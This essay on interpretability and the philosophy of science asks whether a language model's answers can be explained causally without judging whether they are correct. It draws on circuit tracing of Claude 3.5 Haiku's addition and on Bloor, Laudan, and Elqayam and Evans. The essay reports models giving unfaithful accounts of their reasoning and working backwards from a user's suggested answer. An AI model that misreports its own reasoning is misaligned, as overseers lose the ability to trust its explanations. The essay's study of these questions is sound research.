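# Explaining a model's outputs causally without judging whether its reasoning is correct

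## Three questions about a model's answer: what caused it, what it expresses and whether it is right

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Engineers train it with an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the program predicts text well, rather than writing its rules themselves. The trained model can do arithmetic, answer questions about law and describe its own methods in fluent prose, but nobody can tell just by reading those numbers why it gave one answer and not another.

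Someone who asks for an explanation of an answer may want to know what caused it, what it expresses (the beliefs and reasons the text puts forward), or whether it is right. "Why do you think that?" can mean any of these when one person asks another, and in conversation the difference seldom matters. Philosophers, sociologists and psychologists have argued for decades over whether anyone can answer the first two questions without answering the third. Language models make the dispute unusually concrete, because researchers can look inside the system that produced the answer and alter it.

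### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds two-digit numbers. They found that the model uses two paths in parallel, whereas children learn to add the ones, carry, and then add the tens. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the size of the sum. Parts of the network that respond to "something near 36 plus something near 60" fed a part that responds when a sum is near 92. The other path fixed the last digit. In it, a part that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but together they single out 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

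The researchers then asked the model the same sum in conversation, got 95, and asked how it had reached that answer. The reply described the method taught in school: 6 and 9 make 15, carry the 1, then 3, 5 and 1 make 9. When the researchers traced the 95 in this conversation, they found the same parts active as before.

The answer is right, and the method in the reply correctly gives 95. But that method describes at most a fraction of what the model did. The traced computation combined a final 6 with a final 9, but it included no carrying and no separate addition of the tens. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned two skills separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, and it learned to do sums through whatever internal adjustments improved its predictions.

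The tracing produces a hypothesis about the model, because it maps a second network trained to imitate the first. While a model processes a text, it computes many numbers, called activations. These are hard to interpret because a single unit in the network often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore built the second network with 30 million components called features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, and mapped which features drive which others. They tested the map with interventions, which are deliberate changes to an input, an activation or a written reasoning step, made to see what follows. One test used a journal citation in which adding the volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives the year of publication. When the researchers replaced the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9",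 the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if that feature supplies the last digit.

The method's inventors acknowledge that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the imitation network captures the original incompletely. But the addition result has some independent support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same types of feature, for the ones digit and the tens digit of the sum, in the individual neurons of another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without using an imitation network.

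Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, regards Lindsey and colleagues' evidence about algorithms as suggestive, not definitive. Dalton studied addition in Olmo-3, an openly available model, using probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. The probes could tell whether a column had a carry coming in. Dalton then tried to flip that carry and see whether the answer changed to match. On 64 pairs of problems, the most successful technique produced the predicted answer 12.5% of the time in the fully trained model, and another technique never did. The activations therefore contained information about carries, but nobody has shown that the answers depend on it. Dalton leaves open whether the interventions targeted the wrong place. Conversely, tracing a path without a carry in Haiku is good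 evidence about that path, but weaker evidence that the model computes no carry anywhere.

### Terms for the three questions

A causal explanation of an output identifies something that produced it and that, if changed, would change the output. The citation experiment is a small example. Mechanistic interpretability research looks for such explanations in a network's internal parts. A circuit is a subset of those parts that researchers think is responsible for a particular behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) contrast this research with work that relies only on correlations between inputs and outputs. They see a key virtue of mechanistic explanations in showing how one might change or control the behaviour.

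The second question is what the answer expresses. Haiku's reply contains the claim that 6 and 9 make 15, applies a rule for carrying the 1, and uses both to support 95. A reader can identify all of this without knowing anything about activations or checking the sum. The same question arises about representations inside the network. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a pattern of activations, from its content, the thing it represents. Researchers who assign the content "the sum ends in 5" to a vehicle need grounds for doing so.

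Deciding whether an answer is right requires appraisal, which means judging whether the answer is true or whether the reasoning for it is good. An answer is correct if it agrees with the truth or, in a test, with the answer key. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. For example, "All birds fly, penguins are birds, so penguins fly" is a valid argument with a false conclusion.

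Two further terms, faithfulness and plausibility, describe the explanations that models give for their own answers. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the answer, whether or not the answer is right. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a human reader. Both terms apply to the chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write out before a final answer, and to explanations given afterwards, such as Haiku's remark about carrying. According to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), the explanations that models give for their decisions are often plausible but may bear no relation to the computation behind them. However, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which models sometimes gave correct accounts of their own internal states, though inconsistently.

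Under this definition, a statement is faithful if it expresses what caused the answer, whether or not the reasoning is correct. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, which sets out several conditions for a faithful chain of thought, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a model "can itself reason incorrectly". An accurate account of that reasoning would have to include the mistake.

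### How right answers, valid reasoning and faithful statements combine

Crossing the three properties gives eight combinations. Some of the examples below come from published cases and others are inventions to fill a row.

| Answer | Stated reasoning | Statement | Example | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Valid | Faithful | Haiku's written steps find the square root of 0.64 by way of the root of 64, and so does its computation | Lindsey and colleagues |
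| Right | Valid | Unfaithful | Haiku answers 95 for 36 + 59 and then describes carrying the 1 | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Right | Invalid | Faithful | A model reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out both 6s, and writes that it did so | Invented |
| Right | Invalid | Unfaithful | The written steps make a triangle's longest side 16, then use the true value 13 without comment and reach the right perimeter | Barez and colleagues |
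| Wrong | Valid | Faithful | A model that has Sydney as Australia's capital infers, and writes, that the national parliament sits there | Invented |
| Wrong | Valid | Unfaithful | The position of option B leads a model to choose it; the written case for B follows from a false premise and omits the position | Adapted from Barez and colleagues |
| Wrong | Invalid | Faithful | A model adds each column, ignores the carry, gets 85 for 36 + 59 and writes out those steps | Invented |
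| Wrong | Invalid | Unfaithful | A prompt contains the false hint 5 + 12 + 13 = 32; a model gives 32 as its own sum and leaves out the hint | Barez and colleagues |

All eight combinations can occur. Logic excludes only the narrower case of a wrong answer that follows validly from entirely true premises. That restriction links correctness to validity but does not constrain faithfulness, so a marker who has graded both the answer and the argument still does not know whether the argument influenced the answer.

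The last of the three properties is also a matter of degree, which the table doesn't show. Barez and colleagues classify the 36 + 59 reply as a case of omission, where the stated reasoning is "lossy, not false", because it leaves out the stored shortcuts the model used. That seems right for the ones digit but generous for the carrying, which is stated in the reply but absent from the traced path.

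### Discovery and justification

The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach drew a similar distinction in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He observed that actual thinking is "vague and fluctuating" and skips steps that a full argument would need, and he left the study of it to psychology. He proposed that the theory of knowledge should work with a "rational reconstruction", a logical substitute for the thinking that is close to the form in which people communicate their reasoning to others. He illustrated the difference with the way a mathematician finds a theorem and the way the mathematician presents it in public. He called these two settings the context of discovery and the context of justification.

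The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* sets out the usual later reading of the distinction between discovery and justification. Discovery covers how someone comes to have an idea, and justification covers how the idea is defended or tested. Karl Popper described this as a contrast between questions of fact and questions of validity. Many philosophers went on to use it to divide work between disciplines, leaving discovery to psychologists and sociologists and keeping justification for themselves.

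Reichenbach's own scheme was less tidy but suits this subject better. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, argues that he distinguished the psychologist's description of actual thinking from a "descriptive task", in which a philosopher reconstructs the reasoning, including any logical errors. The philosopher judges the result afterwards, in a "critical task". On her reading, the contexts of discovery and justification separate psychology from the descriptive task and leave out criticism. Psychology, description and criticism correspond fairly closely to the questions of cause, content and correctness.

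Aufrecht herself points out a difficulty. Reichenbach wrote that the steps of a reconstruction come "from the point of view of justifiability". Anyone who reconstructs a train of thought has to decide which of its connections count as reasons, and uses some idea of good reasoning to do so. Norms of reasoning can therefore enter a description before anyone evaluates the reasoning. Aufrecht still calls the task mainly descriptive, because it does not ask whether the original thinking was sound.

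Haiku's reply looks much like a rational reconstruction, since it gives a clear public argument for 95. Reichenbach held that nobody may object to a reconstruction merely because actual thinking doesn't conform to it. But he also required it to correspond to the thinking in some way, and the reply does so only for the ones digit. The researchers asked how the model reached 95, and the reply fails to answer that question.

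### Reasons that move and reasons that are good

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) draws a related distinction between motivating reasons, for which someone acts, and normative reasons, which count in favour of acting. In its example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it and may also be her motive. A corrupt minister might have the same good reason to introduce the tax but do so only because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks.

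The same distinction applies to beliefs. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reason someone holds it the basing relation. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a person can have a good reason for a belief without basing the belief on it. Likewise, the carrying method is a good reason to answer 95, and Haiku can give it when asked, but the tracing suggests that the model did not use it to reach its answer.

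Whether a model holds beliefs or acts for reasons is an open question. For most purposes, it is enough to say that a consideration moved a model if the answer causally depended on it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a calculation involving the cosine of 23423, which it cannot work out directly, and told it that a person had already got 4. The model worked backwards from the 4 to an intermediate value that would lead there. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written calculation consistently ended at the new one. When the problem used the square root of 0.64 instead, the suggestion made no difference to the result. The experiment therefore shows that the suggestion moved the model only in the cosine problem, and nobody needs to know the cosine to establish this.

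### Characterising a belief system and evaluating it

Characterising a belief system means describing the beliefs it contains, what supports what, and how the beliefs are revised in response to new information. Evaluating it means judging any of this to be true, false, reasonable or confused. A historian can characterise an ancient astronomer's view by reporting that the astronomer believed the earth stands still, took the absence of any felt motion as support, and added another circle to a planet's path when observations disagreed with the prediction. The historian would be evaluating the view if they added that the earth in fact moves.

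We can do the same for a model that gives 85 for 36 + 59. Suppose it only writes down the last digit of each column's total. That rule accounts for the 85 and predicts 75 for 47 + 38, and we can state, test and use it without saying that both answers are wrong. Calling it "forgetting to carry" implies that the model should have followed the standard method. Characterising is also different from causal explanation, since two models could follow this rule in all their answers and have quite different circuits.

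There are four competing views on how far such descriptions can go without judging whether the reasoning is correct. Some sociologists of science defend a symmetry principle, under which we should explain true and false beliefs by the same types of cause. An opposing view is that the correctness of a piece of reasoning can explain why someone reasoned that way, so only mistakes need a different type of cause. Some philosophers of mind argue that we can't ascribe beliefs to someone without presuming that they are largely rational, which is known as the principle of charity. A fourth view is that a mechanism's function determines what counts as a malfunction, regardless of what any observer thinks.

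## The view that right and wrong conclusions call for the same kind of explanation

Historians and sociologists of science long explained belief in failed theories differently from belief in successful ones. They looked for whatever had misled a failed theory's supporters, such as political loyalty or financial interest, but assumed that a successful theory's supporters had simply found out how things are. They therefore sought a social explanation for phrenology, the nineteenth-century doctrine that the shape of the skull reveals character, but saw little need for one for Newtonian mechanics.

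In the 1970s a group at the University of Edinburgh rejected the division. They called their approach the strong programme, in contrast to a "weak" sociology of science that explained only failures.

### Bloor's four tenets

David Bloor, a leading member of the group, set out four requirements for sociologists in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). They should look for the psychological, social and cultural conditions that bring a belief about (causality). They should study true beliefs as well as false ones, and successes as well as failures (impartiality), and use the same types of cause to explain both (symmetry). They must also be able to explain their own theories in the same way (reflexivity).

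Symmetry requires more than impartiality. A historian could study true and false beliefs equally closely and still explain the true ones by evidence and the false ones by prejudice. This approach would be impartial in Bloor's sense but not symmetrical.

The reason for symmetry is that anyone who looks for causes only behind errors must first decide which beliefs are errors, and that decision determines what they investigate. For example, Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents drift, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. In 1930, a historian taking this approach would have investigated why Wegener believed in drift, but one working in 1970 would have investigated why his critics rejected it, even though the causes of both views in the 1920s had not changed.

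Truth by itself is also a poor explanation of belief, because people fail to believe many true things. The continents were moving in 1930, but most geologists didn't think so. Something else has to explain why people accept a truth when they do, and supporters of the strong programme expect it to be the same kind of cause that leads people to accept falsehoods.

The physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont objected that this view ignores the fact that scientists mostly check their findings against nature or, in mathematics, by logic. The objection has force against anyone who thinks social pressure alone produces scientific belief. But Bloor expected other causes to work alongside social ones, and observation can support false beliefs too. The ancient astronomer, for example, felt no motion and took this as support for a motionless earth.

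The argument for symmetry doesn't depend on the causes being social, so it also applies to a language model, where they lie in the training text, the prompt and the activations. Researchers who looked for causes only behind mistakes would never have traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's correct answer of 95 for 36 + 59, and would have missed the two parallel paths behind it. Verdicts on models also change. When someone corrects a test's answer key, some answers that counted as right become wrong, but the computations that produced them don't change.

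### Describing reasoning without marking it

Psychologists who study reasoning have usually judged whether it is correct. Elqayam and Evans (2011), in *Subtracting “ought” from “is”*, called this habit normativism and argued that their field would be better off without it. In their account, it combines the claim that people's thinking follows some formal system, such as logic or probability theory, with the claim that people ought to follow that system, so psychologists should judge them by it. Peter Wason's experiments in the 1960s did much to undermine the claim that people think logically, but he apparently never doubted that they should, and he concluded that they were irrational. Elqayam and Evans prefer descriptivism, which limits theories of reasoning to explaining and predicting what people do.

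One of their arguments is that psychologists often have several norms to choose from and no good way of choosing. In Wason's selection task, four cards show A, G, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants pick the cards they need to turn over to test this rule: "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". By classical logic the answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Typically only about 10% of participants choose these two, and many choose A and 3.

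Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater judged the same choices by how much information each card can be expected to yield. If As and 3s are both rare, finding an A behind the 3 would be informative, while the back of the 7 would probably show a letter other than A whether or not the rule held. By this standard, choosing A and 3 is sensible, and the participants whom Wason thought illogical were reasoning well.

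Some researchers have used data on how people reason to decide which norm is right for a task. In their early work, Keith Stanovich and Richard West noted that the most able participants tended to give the logical answer, and took this as a sign that logic was the right norm. Oaksford and Chater appealed instead to the answer most people chose. Elqayam and Evans regard both as inferring an "ought" from an "is". Oaksford and Chater's argument, in simplified form, is that people reason roughly as probability theory prescribes, that this serves them well, and that probability theory is therefore the right standard for reasoning. Because both premises are descriptive, the conclusion about how people ought to reason needs a further premise, for instance that people ought to reason in whatever way serves them well, and no experiment can establish that. Philosophers still dispute whether every such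 inference is a fallacy, so Elqayam and Evans claim only that the burden of proof lies with those who make it. Stanovich and West had already given up this approach when Elqayam and Evans wrote, and Oaksford and Chater replied that they were using probability theory descriptively.

The argument from rival norms does not apply to every task, though. Girotto (2011), in *Undisputed Norms and Normal Errors in Human Thinking*, a commentary published with the article, pointed out that some tasks have a single answer that nobody contests. In one experiment, people who had seen a list of 19 men and 20 women judged that it contained more men. Their judgment was wrong by any standard, as is a model's answer of 85 for 36 + 59.

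For cases like these, the better argument is that marking answers right or wrong can hide what people did. Take the rule "if it snows, the path will be icy". It is valid to infer from snow that the path will be icy, and from a path that isn't icy that it hasn't snowed. It is invalid to infer snow from an icy path, or to infer from no snow that the path won't be icy. Psychologists have often scored participants by adding the valid inferences they accept to the invalid ones they reject. Someone who accepts all four inferences then scores two out of four, and so does someone who rejects all four, although they disagreed on every item.

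Wrong answers also differ from one another. Some problems state how common a condition is and how often a test for it gives a false alarm, then ask how likely a person who tests positive is to have the condition. In a 2000 study by Evans and colleagues, some participants repeated how common the condition was, others gave the false-alarm rate, and others gave one minus that rate. Elqayam and Evans complain that the large literature on such problems has almost entirely ignored these differences because researchers were interested in whether people got the answer right.

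They also warn against the reverse inference, from "ought" to "is". Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and some treat a correct answer as a sign that the participant deliberated. But intuition, a guess or a random slip can also produce the right answer, and deliberation can produce the wrong one. Fuller and Samuels (2011), in *Overselling the Case Against Normativism*, reply that giving up norms would not prevent this mistake. A psychologist who didn't endorse probability theory could still believe that it describes deliberate thinking, and would then misread the answers in the same way. They are right. Someone who assumed that Haiku carries the 1 when it adds, merely because that is the familiar method, would be wrong about the model without having judged whether its reasoning is correct.

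There is some evidence that human inferences don't have different causes depending on whether they are valid. In the snow example, a valid inference starts by denying that the path is icy, and an invalid one starts by denying that it snows. Elqayam and Evans report that inferences of both forms show the same bias, which involves difficulty with double negatives, and ask how separate mechanisms could produce it. Two mechanisms could do so, however, if they used a common routine for handling negation. Elqayam and Over (2016), in *From Is to Ought*, describe later work by Trippas and colleagues, who found that a model separating denials from affirmations fitted a large set of responses better than one separating valid from invalid inferences. Singmann and Kellen disputed the statistics, and Trippas and colleagues defended them.

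Elqayam and Evans cite linguistics as a science that has already made the change. Schoolteachers correct "I don't know nothing", but the construction belongs to the grammar of African American Vernacular English, and a linguist who describes what speakers of that variety know has to include it. Such a description is what Noam Chomsky called a theory of competence, an account of the knowledge behind a person's speech rather than the speech itself. It still excludes "kicked Jack ball the", which isn't a sentence, but it doesn't recommend any way of speaking.

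Elqayam and Evans would treat reasoning similarly. They use logic and probability theory to describe how people think, and reserve norms for practical work such as education and therapy. For example, therapists who treat compulsive gamblers have good reason to teach them how probability works.

### The same rule in AI research

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, proposed comparable rules for testing explanations of language-processing systems. Many explanations at the time were heat maps, which shade the words of an input according to how much they supposedly mattered to the system's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers should not test whether an explanation is faithful by asking people how good it looks, because people's ratings measure plausibility. They also ruled out using gold labels, the answers that human annotators have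 marked as correct. Labels reflect what people think a model should do, and researchers need to be able to interpret a model's incorrect predictions "just the same as correct ones". This is close to Bloor's impartiality and symmetry, though Jacovi and Goldberg reached it from the practical problem of evaluating software.

They illustrate the danger with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. An explanation could therefore score highly on a test of users' success without being at all faithful.

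One of the tests they survey avoids this by deleting the words that a heat map ranks highest and checking whether the model's decision changes. The new decision is compared with the model's earlier one, so nobody needs to know the right decision. The test's weakness is that it assumes each part of the input contributes independently of the others.

Jacovi and Goldberg also say that people cannot judge faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation. That seems too strong, because Lindsey and colleagues used their judgement when they concluded from an intervention that a particular feature supplies the last digit of a sum. A more defensible rule is that people should not treat an explanation's appeal as evidence that it is faithful.

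Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a similar separation in their definition of explanatory faithfulness. A neural network computes in successive stages called layers. If *x*ᵢ stands for the model's activations at layer *i*, and *s*ᵢ for the activations that an explanation gives for that layer, the explanation is explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that *s*ᵢ closely matches *x*ᵢ at every layer. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. The addition method taught in school would be behaviourally faithful to any model that always adds correctly, but it would not be explanatorily faithful if the model used a different method. Neither definition mentions the right answer, so if a model wrongly gives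 85 for 36 + 59, a faithful explanation must also arrive at 85.

Researchers still have to choose how close a match they need and how to measure it, and both choices depend on what they want the explanation for. Someone who has to guarantee the safety of a critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that explanations are value-laden. But these values concern the explanation's purpose and don't require anyone to judge the model's answer.

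Ayonrinde and Jaburi do rely on correctness when they argue that a model contains an explanation for researchers to find. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least approximately true. They think neural networks' extraordinarily accurate predictions about new cases would also be a miracle unless the networks' internal representations corresponded to things in the world. The argument starts from a judgement that the predictions are right, so it offers much less support when a model fails. They acknowledge that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

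Interventions give a more even-handed reason to think there is a causal explanation to find. In the citation experiment, Lindsey and colleagues made the model give a wrong year. This was good evidence for their explanation because they had predicted that particular wrong year.

### Whether symmetry makes truth relative or refutes itself

Researchers can explain true and false beliefs in the same way without thinking them equally good, though some critics suspect otherwise. If one model answers 95 when asked to add 36 and 59, and another answers 85, researchers can use the same methods to trace how each model reached its answer, and do the addition themselves to check which is correct.

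Bloor accepted what he called methodological relativism, the view that sociologists should explain all beliefs in the same general way, however they evaluate them. He and his colleague Barry Barnes also made the stronger claim that no standards of reasoning are rational in more than a local sense. But people who reject that claim about standards can still follow the symmetry principle when they explain beliefs. The philosopher Larry Laudan's objection to symmetry is harder to answer in this way, because he argued that sound reasoning is itself a distinct type of cause.

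Critics have argued that reflexivity makes the strong programme self-refuting. If psychological and social causes explain every belief, they also explain the sociologist's belief in the strong programme, and the critics infer that nobody has reason to accept it. Bloor replied that this inference assumes that having a cause discredits a belief. A pocket calculator's correct answers all have physical causes, and they are still correct.

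Elqayam and Evans faced a version of the same charge, since they tell psychologists what they ought to do while objecting to "ought" in psychology. They answered that they were debating how to practise the science, and that their objection applies only to theories of thinking within it. The answer is sound, but researchers who follow the symmetry principle still have to judge their own explanation of a model's answer, even though they don't have to judge the answer itself. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, had to decide whether their map of Haiku was accurate and whether their evidence supported it.

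### Whether competence is already a normative notion

The philosopher Jeffrey Foss raised a more difficult objection. In *Just the Facts, and Only the Facts, About Human Rationality?* (2011), he sympathised with the wish for a value-free science of reasoning but doubted that one was possible. He argued that intelligence is a competence and competence is a normative concept, so no account of intelligence can be entirely descriptive. All brain processes are metabolic, he observed. Scientists single out some of them as information processing because they solve a problem for the organism, and calling something a solution means saying that it does the organism some good.

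Elqayam and Evans reply that they use "competence" as Chomsky did, to mean a body of knowledge, in contrast to performance rather than incompetence. Linguists can describe the competence of a speaker who says "I don't know nothing", even if a schoolteacher would call the sentence wrong. This answers the objection as far as it rests on the everyday meaning of "competence".

Another argument from competence to norms doesn't depend on the word "competence". Buckwalter and Stich (2011), in *Competence, Reflective Equilibrium, and Dual-System Theories*, agree with descriptivism but think that Elqayam and Evans underestimated this argument. The philosopher Nelson Goodman held that people justify rules of inference and the particular inferences they accept by adjusting each to fit the other until the two agree. Jonathan Cohen noticed that a psychologist describing people's competence would start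 from the same accepted inferences and look for the simplest rules that capture most of them. He concluded that the description and the norm must coincide, so people's underlying competence is faultless and all their errors are slips in applying it.

Buckwalter and Stich answer that almost any set of rules could agree in this way with the inferences someone accepts, so the agreement doesn't show that the rules are good. They add that if people have two systems of reasoning, and one varies with education and culture, it is very implausible that each person's competence is faultless. The first answer also applies to language models. If a model never carried when adding, and accepted sums worked out without carrying when it was shown them, its rules and judgements would agree perfectly, but it would still get 36 + 59 wrong.

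A definition of competence doesn't answer Foss's other point, that a science of reasoning needs some way of deciding what to include. People reach conclusions in many ways, some so bizarre that they may not count as reasoning. Achourioti, Fugard and Stenning (2011), in *Throwing the Normative Baby Out with the Prescriptivist Bathwater*, show how this problem arises in experiments. Psychologists often give people two premises and ask what follows. Some participants treat this as a request for proof and accept only what holds in every situation that fits the premises. Others treat the premises as a story and try to work out the one situation its author had in mind. Told that some of the guests are vegetarians, this second group may infer that some are not, which is reasonable in conversation but doesn't follow in logic. Psychologists can't interpret a participant's answers without knowing which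 task the participant is doing, and each task has its own rules.

Elqayam and Evans accept that such rules exist but deny that they are evaluative. The rules of chess define the game, and an observer who works out that two people are playing chess has not said that they play well or that they should be playing. This seems right, but accepting it means conceding something to Foss, because a researcher needs the concept of addition to recognise 85 as an answer to an addition problem, just as the observer needs the rules to recognise a game of chess. Some philosophers would add that a mechanism's purpose sets the standard, independently of any observer. Elqayam and Evans can allow that a standard helps to identify what they study, as long as their explanation of the answer 85 does not depend on its being wrong.

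## The view that correct reasoning is explained by its correctness, and what studies of errors show

Most people would explain a child's belief that seven eights are fifty-six by saying that it is true. If the child thinks they are fifty-four, people look for something that went wrong, such as a slip or a badly learned multiplication table. Bloor, like Elqayam and Evans, would explain both answers in the same way. Their opponents think that the truth of the correct answer is enough to explain why the child believes it, and that only mistakes need a psychological or sociological explanation.

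### Laudan's exception for rational beliefs

Larry Laudan gave this view its best-known formulation in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He called it the arationality assumption, under which sociologists may explain a belief only if its rational merits don't already explain it. Suppose a doctor diagnoses measles from a fever, a rash and white spots inside the cheeks. On this view, the diagnosis is fully explained because those signs are good evidence of measles. If another doctor diagnoses measles in a patient who has none of them, a sociologist may ask whether news of an outbreak influenced the diagnosis.

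Commentators disagree about whether Laudan held the assumption. Thagard (1993), in *Societies of Minds*, says that Laudan considered it without endorsing it, whereas *Truth, rationality and the sociology of science* (1984) tries to rebut Laudan's arguments for it. Thagard objects that, before looking at a particular episode, nobody has a reason to prefer explanations that cite rationality. He also rejects the reverse policy of the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, who proposed a ten-year moratorium on cognitive explanations of science.

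In 1981 Laudan attacked the symmetry principle. According to Feher (1996), who defends Bloor, Laudan divided it into three claims: that the same types of cause explain true and false beliefs, rational and irrational ones, and successful and unsuccessful ones. He argued against the claim about rationality by defining a belief as rational if the person who holds it can give reasons for it and had those reasons before adopting it. He concluded that rational beliefs result from reasoning and irrational ones do not, so they must have different causes.

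Bloor replied in the same year that the meaning of "rational" shifts during Laudan's argument, from a description to an evaluation and from a property of individuals to a property of groups. The first shift matters more here. We can find out whether someone reasoned their way to a belief without judging whether they reasoned well. Feher makes a related point using the philosopher W. H. Newton-Smith's example of someone who believes that there are seven planets because there are seven virtues. That person has a reason, so the belief is rational by Laudan's definition. If Laudan excludes it because the reason is bad, he is relying on a standard of good reasoning that his definition does not include.

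Feher adds that judgements about good reasons change, as verdicts on continental drift did. Kepler held that the moon's attraction causes the tides. Galileo dismissed this theory as irrational and defended his own, which we now think was badly supported. Laudan's view would require a new explanation of Kepler's belief whenever the judgement of his reasons changed.

The part of Laudan's argument that holds up is the causal difference between beliefs that people reason their way to and beliefs that they don't. Language models show something similar. Claude 3.5 Haiku's written steps matched its computation when it took the square root of 0.64, but in the cosine problem it worked backwards from the number that the user had suggested. Either process can produce a right or wrong answer, however, since a model can work step by step to a wrong total or copy a right one from the prompt.

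Freedman (2005), in *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain*, accepts Bloor's relativism but rejects symmetry. She argues that a community's norms of reasoning, such as the rule against holding inconsistent beliefs, are among the causes of its members' beliefs. When people check their beliefs, they discard some for conflicting with a standard they accept. Surviving this check is a cause of the beliefs they keep, and it is absent when someone forms a belief in ignorance of the standard. Barnes and Bloor agree that reasons can be causes, but they never say how to classify causes. Freedman asks how an intellectual commitment could be the same type of cause as a grudge or a mind-altering drug.

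That complaint is fair, and it also applies to experiments on language models. But in Freedman's argument, the norm a person follows has the causal role, whether or not the norm is sound. A gambler who bets on black after five reds because he believes black is due is also following a norm, and it influences his bet just as a sounder norm would influence a statistician's.

### BACON and the symmetry principle

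The philosopher Peter Slezak thought that computers had refuted the strong programme by experiment. In *Scientific Discovery by Computer* (1989), he pointed to BACON, a series of programs from Herbert Simon's research group that find laws in tables of numbers. Slezak reasoned that if BACON, which has no career, politics or social class, can find a law that Kepler found, then social causes are not needed to explain the discovery.

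According to Downes, in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery* (1990), the programs apply rules of thumb to the data, such as considering the ratio of two quantities that increase together, or the product of two quantities when one rises as the other falls. Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the sun, *D*, to the time it takes to orbit, *P*. The table shows the rules applied to three invented planets with convenient numbers.

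| Quantity | Planet 1 | Planet 2 | Planet 3 | What the program does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D* | 1 | 4 | 9 | |
| *P* | 1 | 8 | 27 | *D* and *P* rise together, so it tries *D*/*P* |
| *D*/*P* | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | This falls as *D* rises, so it multiplies them |
| *D*²/*P* | 1 | 2 | 3 | This rises as *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies them |
| *D*³/*P*² | 1 | 1 | 1 | The value is constant, so it reports a law |

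*Social Studies of Science* printed replies to Slezak's article in the same issue, including Collins (1989), *Computers and the sociology of scientific knowledge*. Harry Collins's general position was that such programs depend on the social knowledge of the people who prepare their input and interpret their output. Simon himself acknowledged that BACON left open where the data came from. Kepler did not have a tidy table with two rows, or any assurance that a simple law connected the rows.

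Downes, who was criticizing Simon rather than Slezak, argues that discovery is partly social, because a finding becomes a discovery only when other scientists accept it and because several people may have produced it. Simon and a colleague wrote another program, KEKADA, to simulate how Hans Krebs discovered the ornithine cycle, a series of chemical reactions in the body. KEKADA models one scientist, but for much of the work on the cycle, Krebs's assistant Henseleit did all the experiments and kept all the laboratory notes while Krebs pursued the theory. Downes accepts that a program could in principle model two scientists, so he objects to Simon's account of discovery, not to computer models as such.

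Thagard reads Slezak as rejecting only some sociologists' claim to explain everything. On that reading Slezak has a point, because much of what BACON does with its table has no social explanation. But this doesn't affect symmetry, because the same rule of thumb that starts BACON towards Kepler's law can also lead it to a false law. If a clerk had miscopied the periods of the three planets as 1, 4 and 9, *D*/*P* would be 1 for every planet, and BACON would stop there and report that as a law.

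In a later attack, *Bloor's Bluff*, Slezak (1991) compared the strong programme to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by outside stimuli and avoided talk of mental states. Cognitive scientists explain beliefs by internal rules and representations, and Bloor dismissed such explanations as "psychologism". Slezak's criticism of Bloor's choice of causes is reasonable, but symmetry doesn't depend on that choice.

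### "It said 95 because 36 + 59 is 95"

People explain a model's answers by their correctness, and such explanations are informative. But it is hard to say how a fact about numbers could cause a computer to print anything.

Researchers cannot change the sum of 36 and 59 to test whether the model's answer changes with it. If they change the question to 37 + 59, the answer becomes 96, but this shows only that the answer depends on the numbers in the prompt. They can also keep the question the same and change the activations, as Lindsey and colleagues did in the citation example, and the answer then changes although the true sum does not. During a run, the activations determine the answer, and the true sum has no further influence.

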